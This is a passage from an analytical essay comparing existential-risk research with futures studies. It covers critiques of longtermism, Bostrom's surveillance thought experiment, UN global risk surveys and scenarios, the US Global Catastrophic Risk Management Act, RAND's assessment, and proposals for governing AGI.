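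Philosophers have tried to make the definitions more precise. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares several, including some based on extinction and others that are more purely descriptive. She suggests that a loss of potential, properly understood, may amount to a loss of expected value. That would make the idea clearer, but someone would still have to say how valuable each possible future is, which was Cremer and Kemp's objection.

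Researchers can't completely separate forecasts from ideals. As interpretive futurists would point out, a researcher who counts deaths instead of lost languages has already made a choice about what matters. Still, people with very different ideals can use the same forecast if it specifies a number of deaths and a date.

### The charges against the methods

In *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, July 2021), the critic Émile Torres quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, as saying that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario". Torres calls the statement perplexing. Cremer and Kemp think it is naive to ask whether climate change is an existential risk. They would ask how much warming adds to the total risk, given societies' vulnerabilities and possible responses.

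Counting indirect effects could greatly change estimates of the risk from climate change. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a major nuclear war this century, and a 10 per cent chance that such a war would end civilisation. If severe warming raised the chance of war to 25 per cent, it would add half a percentage point to the risk of collapse, even if the warming itself came nowhere near killing everyone. Ord put the existential risk from climate change at about 0.1 per cent. He discusses indirect effects as "risk factors", but Cremer and Kemp say he gives priority to direct risks.

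This criticism fits the best-known books better than the whole field. Other researchers at the Cambridge centre had classified catastrophes by how systems fail, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Book Review* faults *The Precipice* for concentrating on the most extreme scenarios and overestimating civilisation's resilience. Cremer and Kemp reply that hardly anyone uses the alternatives. One paper they favour, from 2018, had 24 citations in May 2021, while Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 between them. Bostrom's papers were much older, but they still averaged about five times as many citations per paper per year.

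Critics also object to multiplying tiny probabilities by vast numbers. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Researchers often answer that the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is not tiny. That is a reasonable defence of work on AI, but it doesn't address Bostrom's example, in which he valued reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

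Another charge is technological determinism, the assumption that dangerous inventions will arrive whatever anyone does. Cremer and Kemp offer weather modification as a counterexample. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. An international convention banned hostile weather modification in 1976, and research seems to have declined. Changing the weather was never very profitable, though, so the case is only a modest guide to AI.

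The field now quite often considers stopping the development of a technology, which Cremer and Kemp had complained it rarely did. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recall that the Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-forecasters now urge companies to pause as well, although the companies have kept going.

### Emergency powers and citizens' assemblies

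Cremer and Kemp worry most that a government could use the fear of extinction to justify almost anything. In 2019 Bostrom considered an invention that would let small groups destroy civilisation by fairly simple means. He concluded that only worldwide surveillance and preventive policing might then keep people safe. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send drones or police.

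He made this proposal conditional on such an invention, which his critics sometimes forget. Cremer and Kemp would rather prevent the invention, but a worldwide ban would also need inspectors, so the two sides differ partly over how much surveillance is tolerable. Cremer and Kemp argue that emergency powers are dangerous, citing a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more of these powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because governments may also use more powers when a rescue is already going badly. The Weimar Republic, where emergency rule helped the Nazis to power, is a better example of the danger.

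They propose making the field more democratic by bringing in a wider range of people and having assemblies of ordinary citizens approve its policies. They argue that everyone has a stake in the outcome, that diverse groups reason better, and that voters are unlikely to accept a policy that might kill many of them.

The second argument depends partly on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a varied group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individuals. In the model, everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer, whereas people disagree about whether posthumans would be a triumph or a disaster. Variety also does not guarantee good forecasts, since the public was among the groups that most underestimated recent progress in AI.

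An assembly could sensibly decide whether a new vaccine is worth a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic, but it could not find out whether that estimate was right. The United States is also an awkward exception to the fail-safe argument, because it was a democracy when it gave one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp themselves cite this case as an example of how fear erodes democracy.

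### Torres and the charge of utopianism

Torres once worked in catastrophic-risk research, wrote a history of the field with S. J. Beard, and turned against longtermism in 2019. Torres's *Against longtermism* calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres argues that if trillions of people might one day live in a near-perfect world, suffering today looks trivial, and true believers might justify violence to protect that world.

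Torres develops the charge in *Treacherous Utopia*, an article in *Farsight*, the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies. Torres compares longtermism with the Nazis' promised thousand-year empire and with the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which killed tens of millions. These cases show that utopian movements can be murderous, but not how often they are. Some, such as the Shakers, were peaceful.

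Olle Häggström, who supports longtermism, has given a better illustration of the danger. He imagines intelligence officers telling an American president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. By Bostrom's cautious count, that is an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than a hundred times the population of Germany, so the arithmetic seems to favour destroying the country. A more careful calculation would probably favour not attacking, because an attack could start a world war with a higher risk of extinction than the weapon posed, but a frightened president might act without making that calculation.

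Torres gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb data centres that violate an international ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. By Torres's account, the reasoning is that a nuclear war might kill five billion people and leave three billion to rebuild, while AI would kill everyone.

Torres has found a real weakness in longtermism, but Yudkowsky is a poor example of it, because his conclusion doesn't depend on future people. He expects AI to kill everyone alive, and eight billion deaths are worse than five billion. Longtermism makes more difference when the danger is less certain. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths among the living is 80 million. An air strike that removed the danger would, on average, save more of them than it killed only if it raised the chance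 of the five-billion-death war by less than 1.6 percentage points. Once 10¹⁶ future lives are added, nearly any war that humanity could recover from seems acceptable if it removes the danger.

Anders Sandberg of FHI replies to Torres in the same article. He says he has never met a longtermist who condones violence, and that the movement constantly debates extremism and the paradoxes of near-infinite value. Religion has led to wars, and the search for justice led to the Gulag, but he sees no reason to give up spirituality or justice. He wants critics to look at what people actually believe and do. He also thinks people should spread their efforts over several moral views, in case the one they prefer is wrong.

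Some of Torres's quotations support Sandberg's complaint. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but leaves out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable disaster as "a small misstep for mankind", but in the next sentence Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard a global collapse and an existential catastrophe as equally unimaginable evils. Sandberg's defence is also incomplete, because a movement can debate extremism for years and still have members who draw extreme conclusions.

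The Copenhagen magazine gives both of them plenty of space. It cautiously concludes that extreme ideologies do take time to mature, but that Torres treats moderate and radical versions of similar ideas as the same thing.

### Other reactions from futures studies

In 2024 a futures journal published a philosopher's review of *The Precipice*. The reviewer opened with a passage from H. G. Wells's "The Extinction of Man" and broadly welcomed the book, but mainly criticized Ord's one-in-a-thousand estimate for nuclear war, which looked too low after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The reviewer also treated Ord's one in six as the chance that the world will end, the mistake Cremer and Kemp had complained about. The review does not draw on the visionary or interpretive traditions.

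The Future Threats Lab, run by researchers in the Department of War Studies at King's College London, offers more of an alternative. Its members study threats to human communities as well as to the species. In NCRM's *The Future is Human*, the summary of a September 2024 panel, they contrast this approach with research on extinction alone and with research that puts the survival of states first. The lab's *What are Future Threats?* lists seven categories, including war and genocide, societal threats and "the unknown/unimaginable". The harms range from the physical or cultural destruction of one community to the extinction of life on the planet.

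A storm surge that drowned everyone in the fishing town planning for 2060 would belong on this scale, but it would not change an estimate of human extinction. If the residents survived but had to scatter across the country, the town's way of life could still disappear, and the King's approach would count that too. King's College London's *Future Threats Lab* also raises concerns about possible "unethical and exploitative practice" in solutions to existential threats. A sea wall that saved the hotel by flooding the next village would be a small example.

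The King's researchers unfairly describe existential-risk work as concerned only with extinction, since people in that field also study famine and recoverable collapse. Their own broad use of "catastrophic" also creates a problem. According to Future Threats Lab's *Events & Activities*, in November 2024 the lab helped bring together 25 senior people from politics, business and other fields to discuss whether wealth inequality in Britain poses "perhaps even catastrophic risks". Inequality may do great harm, but if "catastrophic" covers both inequality and a nuclear winter, the word does little to help a government choose between them. A meeting of senior stakeholders is also not an obvious way to hear from threatened communities.

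Bareis and his two colleagues work in technology assessment, but their method is close to that of the interpretive futurists: they looked for unstated assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many describe AI as if it were a person and few discuss who owns the machines, who supplies the power or what governments might do, which are useful questions for anyone writing a scenario.

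The sample limits what Bareis and colleagues can conclude. They restricted it to journals and proceedings in two databases, although they knew that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Some papers in the sample define dangerous AI as conscious AI. Many researchers on the subject would consider consciousness irrelevant, because a machine that pursues a harmful goal could be dangerous whether or not it feels anything.

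### Andersson on knowledge and will

Andersson (2024) argues in *Just Out of Our Reach* that "the problem of the future is very rarely a problem of not knowing," whereas forecasters and many of their critics assume that the main difficulty is how little anyone knows. She thinks people often know a great deal but lack the will or capacity to act, or cannot agree on which knowledge matters. In her view, we have the knowledge and institutions to deal with our long-term problems and choose not to use them.

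She adds that foresight tools can make delay look reasonable. Economists who discount the future at 5 per cent a year value a million dollars of climate damage a century from now at about $7,600 today. A government that repeats this calculation every year will always conclude that most of the burden belongs to someone else.

Andersson's argument fits climate change well. Scientists have known for decades that emissions must fall, and a more precise forecast would persuade few governments to act. It fits nuclear war fairly well, since leaders can reduce their arsenals without knowing exactly how high the soot would rise. It fits AI and engineered diseases much less well, because experts still disagree about the size of the danger and which remedies would work. Will and knowledge also affect each other, since a minister whose advisers give very different estimates has an easy excuse to wait.

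Her essay complicates Cremer and Kemp's remedy too. She draws on scholars who think modern democracy inherently favours living voters over future generations. She also doubts that every appeal to an emergency is bad for democracy, because problems often become emergencies only when people fail to deal with them in time.

Andersson calls FHI's longtermism "utilitarian, hyperrational" and lists it, in passing and with little argument, among the perversions of concern for future generations. Longtermists share at least one of her complaints, since they too object to discounting future people's welfare just because it is in the future. She prefers the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that a technology that threatens human existence is not a good technology. She doesn't hold up futures studies as a model either, and calls it "still very much a domain of white academic thinking".

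### Ćirković's defence of transhumanism

Milan Ćirković, the astrophysicist who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, is much more combative than Sandberg. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026), he attacks two recent books, one by the critic Adam Kirsch and the other by the science journalist Adam Becker. Kirsch presented transhumanists and the environmentalists who would welcome human extinction as twin threats to humanity. Becker attacked existential-risk research and space settlement as projects of Silicon Valley billionaires.

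Ćirković replies to Kirsch that posthumans need not replace us, since simple microbes flourished after complex cells evolved and birds flourished after mammals spread. These examples show that coexistence is possible, but not that it is likely. The Neanderthals, by contrast, vanished after modern humans reached Europe, and sailors and their animals unintentionally wiped out the dodo. Ćirković uses the same argument to dismiss as "unsupported nonsense" the fear that advanced AI will exterminate us. He therefore defends the study of existential risk while rejecting what many of its researchers consider the greatest risk.

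He argues against Becker that no future is possible unless people manage existential risks, and that studying these risks is the foundation of all thinking about the future. If "existential" means extinction, the first claim is almost a truism, but the second doesn't follow from it, because people who studied only how to avoid extinction wouldn't learn which future to aim for. The argument also supports only the part of the field that Cremer and Kemp already accept, and gives no reason to think that a world without posthumans would be a catastrophe.

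Ćirković makes a stronger argument when he cites the futurist Richard Slaughter's principle that people today should respect the autonomy of the future. He thinks Kirsch violates this principle by treating humanity as something that should stay as it is. Slaughter would be reluctant to side with him, having dismissed Ray Kurzweil's posthuman hopes as a late-industrial fantasy. But anyone who wants later generations to choose for themselves should find it hard to forbid them all enhancement forever.

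In his book, Becker asks what people should want if not an immortal future in space, and answers, "I don't know." Ćirković treats this as bankruptcy, which is too harsh, since a critic can spot a bad plan without having a better one, though the lack of an alternative would still have worried Fred Polak.

### Existential hope

Catastrophic-risk research has a visionary side. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define existential hope as the chance of something extremely good happening. They call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

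Hoping for a better future and seeking a safer one can lead to different choices. Suppose extinction is worth 0, survival in a world like ours is worth 20, and each has a 50 per cent chance, so the expected value is 10. Halving the risk of extinction raises it to 15. Building fairer institutions, so that survival is worth 40, raises it to 20 with the risk unchanged. Maxipok would favour halving the risk, even though building fairer institutions would produce the higher expected value. Expected value therefore reflects how good the future is as well as whether humanity survives, but the formula cannot show that fairness is worth the extra 20 points.

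Some writers in the field have also described good futures. In "Letter from Utopia" (2008), Bostrom has a posthuman describe a life of far greater understanding and joy. Ord ends *The Precipice* with humanity spreading through space. Polak would have recognised both as images of a radically different world. Such images may even help people care about extinction. In surveys, Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that people were more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad when they were asked to imagine a very good long-term future.

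Torres also thinks positive images of the future matter, and told the Copenhagen magazine that people can embrace long-term thinking through "piecemeal change", without planning to fill the universe with digital beings. The dispute is therefore largely about which images to offer and who gets to offer them.

The best-known existential-risk books are mostly by philosophers and scientists. Ord says that everyone should take part in the Long Reflection, but he has already ruled out some answers, such as completely renouncing further technological progress, which he counts as a "desired dystopia". He can reply that permanent renunciation would take the choice away from later generations, but settling other galaxies would also be hard to reverse.

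In 2022 the Future of Life Institute held a public contest for hopeful accounts of life in 2045. The rules required entrants to assume that human-level AI had existed for at least five years, which ruled out describing a good world that had decided against building it.

Nothing is off limits in the fantasy phase of Robert Jungk's future workshops. Other futurists are less open, and a company that pays for a workshop usually chooses who attends and what they discuss.

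Jungk's openness also works partly because little is at stake for outsiders. If twenty residents choose a floating clinic and it fails, the town can choose something else. A citizens' assembly like the one Cremer and Kemp want might have to decide whether people may redesign their descendants or give machines control of a government. However varied its members were, they would still be deciding for people who could not reverse the decision.

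## Governments and the United Nations bring the two together, 2021–2026

In September 2021 three futures organisations asked the United Nations (UN) for an office to study threats to human survival. The same month Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a UN futures laboratory and a regular report on global risks. National officials were also interested in both fields. At Futures Week 2023, an online conference run by the Canadian government's foresight unit, a former foresight official from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) chaired a panel on existential risk. The speakers included the deputy director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and a co-chair of the Brazilian branch of the Millennium Project, though their appearance together is not by itself evidence that either field used the other's work.

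### An office for human survival

The Millennium Project is a futures organisation that collects expert opinion through branches around the world. It was founded in 1996, after a feasibility study involving Theodore Gordon's Futures Group. Its head, Jerome Glenn, signed the 2021 letter with the leaders of the World Futures Studies Federation and the Association of Professional Futurists. The Millennium Project's *200 Leaders Call for New UN Office to Coordinate Global Research* (2021) lists dangers that concerned them, including a weakening of the Earth's magnetic shield, poisonous gas from warming oceans, and uncontrolled nanotechnology or artificial intelligence (AI).

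The idea for a UN "Office on Strategic Threats" came from a 24-hour online conversation in March 2021. The Millennium Project counted nearly a thousand participants from 65 countries, some from the transhumanist organisation Humanity+. Futurists and transhumanists therefore worked on the proposal together, and they asked only for a study of whether the office was feasible.

The Millennium Project's *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* records that the letter reached Guterres on 2 September. He published his own plan, *Our Common Agenda*, days later, so the letter can hardly have shaped it. The plan included a summit on the future, the futures laboratory, the risk report, a declaration on future generations and a special envoy for them. Glenn was delighted, and wrote that no Secretary-General had been so aware of foresight or so willing to put it at the front of UN reform.

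In 2022 the Millennium Project asked 189 professionals from 54 countries about five of Guterres's proposals. It used a "real-time" Delphi, an online survey in which participants see the group's answers as they come in and can change their own at any time. According to the project's *Five UN Foresight Elements of Our Common Agenda* (2022), over half the panel rated the futures laboratory the most critical of the five, and nearly 40 per cent considered the risk reports very critical. Foresight professionals were likely to favour more foresight, so the 983 written comments are more informative than the ratings.

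Some panellists again wanted a UN office of existential risks, because long-term dangers are usually neglected in favour of short-term ones. Others wanted the risk reports to give opportunities equal weight. One thought the reports should concentrate on "preferred futures and threats to them", which would have joined the two fields by showing readers what each danger threatened. Another wrote that the UN's problem was persuasion rather than information, and Jenny Andersson later made a similar argument.

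### What governments promised in 2024

At their summit in New York in September 2024, world leaders opened the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) by saying they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". They also called it a moment of hope and wrote of a "breakthrough" to a better future. The opening uses the vocabulary of catastrophic-risk research within a few lines of language close to that of the visionary tradition.

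The Pact for the Future contains 56 promised actions, on subjects from hunger to outer space. They include strengthening the international response to "complex global shocks" and working towards a world without nuclear weapons. None is legally binding. According to the United Nations' record of the debate, Russia's representative complained that states had agreed to settle the text by consensus and had not done so. The General Assembly refused to consider Russia's amendment and adopted the pact.

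The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* asks governments to take later generations into account when they make policy. Our Future Agenda's *Declaration on Future Generations* summarises the first action as building long-term thinking into all policies with the help of data, science and foresight. But in the UN declaration's preamble, governments called investment in peace, development and human rights "the most effective way to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations". Longtermists would want evidence for that, because they think a modest cut in the risk of extinction might do more for later generations than a great deal of development. Governments avoided the conflict by assuming that what helps people now also helps people later. That is often true, but the assumption doesn't help a state that has to choose between a hospital and a vaccine stockpile.

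### The first Global Risk Report

Guterres's risk report began as a survey. The United Nations (2024) defined a global risk as an event or condition that would significantly harm a large portion of humanity and the planet. UN staff and researchers at the University of Denver took more than 100 risks from over 40 existing reports and narrowed them to 28. A risk-perception institute in Singapore led the survey's design and analysed the answers, according to the National University of Singapore's *Global risk vulnerabilities an alarming concern*.

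Between February and May 2024, 1,786 people responded, and the researchers kept 1,111 of the responses. They came from governments, companies, accredited campaign groups, universities and the UN itself, in 136 countries, though 46 per cent were from Europe and North America. The questions had three parts:

1. Respondents rated all 28 risks from 1 to 7, first for how likely each was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and then for how severe the harm would be. They also said when they expected it.
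2. For five risks picked at random, they named other risks that might cause it, worsen it or follow from it.
3. For the same five, they rated from 1 to 7 how well international institutions could spot the risk coming, make it less likely and limit the damage. Each risk's preparedness score therefore comes from about 200 people.

The UN combined likelihood and severity ratings into an importance score. The published scores look like the product of the two ratings, which would make 49 the maximum. The UN then listed 11 "global vulnerabilities", which were risks that respondents considered important and thought institutions were not ready for.

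| Risk | Importance (rank) | Preparedness | Listed as a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 (1st) | 4.8 | No |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 (3rd) | 4.0 | Yes |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 (10th) | 4.3 | No |
| Biorisks, meaning outbreaks of any origin | 32.3 (11th) | 4.3 | Yes |
| New pandemic | 32.1 (12th) | 4.2 | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 (16th) | 4.2 | No |
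| AI and other frontier technologies | 31.0 (17th) | 4.1 | Yes |
| Event in or from space | 23.4 (28th) | 3.6 | No |

War scored slightly higher than biorisks for importance and the same for preparedness, but only biorisks made the UN's list of vulnerabilities. The scores were so close that inclusion depended on where the cut-off fell.

The scales are also poorly suited to catastrophic-risk research, because extinction can score no higher than 7 for severity, the same as anything else a respondent considers extremely severe. A danger that is nearly certain and fairly harmful could score 35 (7 × 5), while one that is unlikely but would kill everyone could score 14 (2 × 7). The UN presented the survey as a study of perceptions, and it is good evidence of what worries people who deal with the UN, but it cannot show which dangers threaten the most lives.

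### Four stories about cooperation

The UN Futures Lab, which Guterres had proposed, used the survey to write four scenarios extending to 2050. In "Breakdown", countries abandon their climate promises, ice shelves collapse, and states with satellites and AI protect themselves while others flood. In "Status Quo", a convincing fake video shows a country preparing for war against an ally. In "Progress", governments share vaccines during a new pandemic. In "Breakthrough", governments and companies end a worldwide failure of computer security within hours.

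This is the most thorough joint work in the UN documents. Risk-perception researchers ran the survey, which supplied the links between risks, and futurists wrote the stories. Two of the methods came from the school of futures studies that Jim Dator led in Hawai'i, and a computer model from the University of Denver supplied projections. The UN also consulted the Simon Institute and the Global Challenges Foundation, which both work on catastrophic risk, and thanked Clarissa Rios Rojas, who had worked with CSER on getting such research to policymakers. Their role was limited to commenting and reviewing.

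The scenarios are flawed as an argument for cooperation because the lab varied the disaster as well as the amount of cooperation. A reader can't tell whether the fourth world does better because its governments work together or because a computer failure is easier to fix than a collapsed ice shelf. Giving all four worlds the same pandemic would have made a fairer test. The UN's scenarios are also ranked from bad to good, with the most cooperative one as the best, whereas Dator didn't rank his own four types of future (continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation) and wanted people to look for something worth having in each. None of the UN's scenarios includes a nuclear war.

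### War moves up

The first report is dated 2024 but came out in the summer of 2025. Dawn (2025) covered it that August, more than a year after the survey closed. The second report came out on 15 September 2026 and used answers from 1,300 people in 155 countries.

Large-scale war had risen further than any other risk. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) explains that it climbed 16 places in imminence, or how soon people expect the harm. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) also reports the 16-place climb, which can't have been in importance because war had already been tenth. The allAfrica headline overstates the result, since the United Nations found that inaction on climate change was still the most important risk overall.

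Thirty-six per cent of respondents expected large-scale war to harm much of humanity within a year, and 76 per cent expected it within seven years. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities of war. If every respondent's estimate of the chance of war rose from 40 to 60 per cent, the share expecting war would rise from zero to 100 per cent.

Worry about AI and the concentration of power in technology companies also rose sharply, while biorisks and pandemics fell more in importance than any other risk. Nothing suggests that new diseases became much less likely between 2024 and 2026. According to allAfrica, the UN warned that environmental risks had become less visible without becoming less dangerous, and that risks often receive less funding when they get less attention. The same is surely true of pandemics. A government that set its budget by this survey would be preparing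 for the risks that had recently been in the news.

### A review for the disaster office

Catastrophic-risk researchers had a much larger part in another UN project. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies worldwide, commissioned two members of CSER to review the research for a briefing note on hazards that could lead to catastrophe or extinction. The note, which drew on their review, came out in 2023, and the review itself came out in 2025.

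Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, first had to choose definitions that a disaster agency could use. They limited existential risk to extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse, leaving out Bostrom's criterion of lost potential. They used the one-tenth threshold to define a global catastrophe, but also included recoverable disasters that change humanity's course.

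They found that governments manage these dangers one hazard at a time and seldom consider the worst cases. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors. In 2022 Russia became the first country to complain to the Security Council under the treaty, but the Council rejected the proposed investigation for lack of evidence. In a pandemic, the World Health Organization can declare an international emergency, but its advice is not binding, and during Covid-19 most countries acted largely on their own.

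Asteroids are the encouraging exception. Space agencies and observatories regularly rehearse for an impact and have an international warning network, which acts when an object has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. When asteroid 2024 YR4 exceeded that threshold, the network shared its data with governments. Astronomers made more observations and by April 2025 had ruled out a collision with the Earth.

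Respondents to the UN's survey, by contrast, thought institutions were less prepared for an event in space than for any of the other 27 risks. They may have been right, since that category also includes solar storms and satellite failures, but many may not have known about the asteroid network. Comparing the survey with the review would have let the UN distinguish unprepared institutions from little-known ones, but the first risk report doesn't make that comparison.

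Sundaram and Mani are less careful about volcanoes, where they report an argument that compares two different risks. The argument, from a paper Mani co-wrote, is that Toby Ord wildly underestimated the danger by putting it at 1 in 10,000 this century, when it could be as high as 1 in 6. Ord's figure is the chance that an eruption causes an existential catastrophe, while the paper's is the chance of a very large eruption. Both could be right if such an eruption had about a 1 in 1,700 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Mani's practical point still holds, because an eruption that humanity would easily survive could still cut shipping routes and undersea cables, and governments spend little on preparing for one.

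Futures studies has a small place in the review. Sundaram and Mani name horizon scanning and scenarios among the field's common methods, and repeat a recommendation that the UN use more foresight on catastrophic risks. They list Dator's former centre in Hawai'i among the relevant institutions, but discuss none of the main futures thinkers. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024), written by different authors, had brought together foresight methods for work on the environment and sustainable development, so the council supported both fields, but in separate documents.

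### The American law and RAND

The United States went further than the UN in one respect, by making it a legal duty to assess catastrophic risk. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. As Sundaram and Mani quote it, the law covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization". Its examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe changes to the climate, and new technologies. Sundaram and Mani could not find out how Congress had chosen these examples.

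The law required the Department of Homeland Security to estimate separately how likely each of these risks was over the next 30 years and how much harm it would do. Seth Baum had made the same distinction in 2020. Officials also had to plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, a subject Herman Kahn had studied with more optimism about recovery. The law defines existential risk as the possibility of human extinction.

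RAND, which had once forecast nuclear war for military planners, did the assessment for the department and published it in 2024. The assessment covered the threats the law gave as examples, with AI as the new technology. The researchers mainly reviewed existing studies and consulted specialists. They compared the threats by how many people they could kill and how they could affect ecosystems, societies and human capabilities.

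They concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade. The increase comes from human activity, since asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are no more likely than they used to be. They treated AI largely as a way other catastrophes could become more likely or worse, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

RAND's assessment is weakest on the newest threats, such as AI, because it has no record of past catastrophes to draw on, as geologists have for eruptions. RAND did not combine the threats into a single probability. The law requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is often enough for volcanoes but too seldom for AI, since some AI forecasters moved their predicted dates by a year or more within 2026 alone.

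Futures studies had little influence on either the law or RAND's work. Officials wanted to know what could go wrong, how badly, and who would be responsible for food and shelter afterwards. They had no obvious need to describe a preferred future, although any recovery plan involves some idea of the society people would want to rebuild.

### The Millennium Project and artificial general intelligence

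The Millennium Project, meanwhile, had shifted its attention from an office for all threats to a single threat, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that can deal with new problems across as wide a range as a person can. In 2023 the organisation published the answers of 55 AI experts and leaders to 22 questions about how to govern the change from today's specialised systems to AGI. It then ran a real-time Delphi on possible rules and institutions.

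In September 2024, together with the World Futures Studies Federation and the World Academy of Art and Science, it wrote to the incoming president of the UN General Assembly. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (2024) reports that 230 leaders in AI, futures research, business and politics signed the letter. They warned that developers could release many unregulated versions of AGI within ten years, and asked the president to convene a special session.

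The following year Glenn chaired a panel on AGI for a council of former General Assembly presidents. The panel included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded CSER. It proposed an observatory to watch progress towards AGI, a system for certifying that AGI is safe, a UN convention and a study of whether to create an agency. Glenn, a futurist, and Tallinn, a leading funder of catastrophic-risk research, had now signed the same recommendations, a closer connection than any in the risk reports. The connection in method was looser, because the panel argued for institutions and did not try to estimate the risk.

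The proposals were received respectfully but had little visible effect. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but governments had already promised both in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the 2024 pact. On 23 November 2026, Al Jazeera reported, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His proposal resembles the convention Glenn's panel wanted, but this is poor evidence of the panel's influence, because by then many governments, scientists and AI companies were asking for something similar and AI systems had improved enormously. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the deadline will fall under his successor.

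### Who got to name the risks

The visionary tradition had a small place in this work. The pact promised a better future in general terms, and one of the Futures Lab's four scenarios, "Breakthrough", was positive. But "Breakthrough" mostly describes governments handling an emergency well. People in it live much as they do now, and Fred Polak would hardly have called it an image of the future.

Interpretive work had an even smaller role. Cornelius Holtorf, who holds a UNESCO chair on how people will use and understand heritage in the future, answered the Millennium Project's Delphi survey. In *Our Common Agenda*, a blog post about his answers, he asked for the UN summit to include ordinary people reflecting on their own lives and cultural practices (Holtorf, 2022). Other panellists wanted to involve the poorest villages and people who can't read. The risk survey, by contrast, went to officials,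 companies, accredited organisations and experts.

An interpretive futurist would probably have started with the list of 28 risks. The "mass movement of people" ranked ninth, above war, and the United Nations defined it to include people who move by choice for work. But a family leaving a coast lost to the sea moves to survive, and the danger for them is being stopped.
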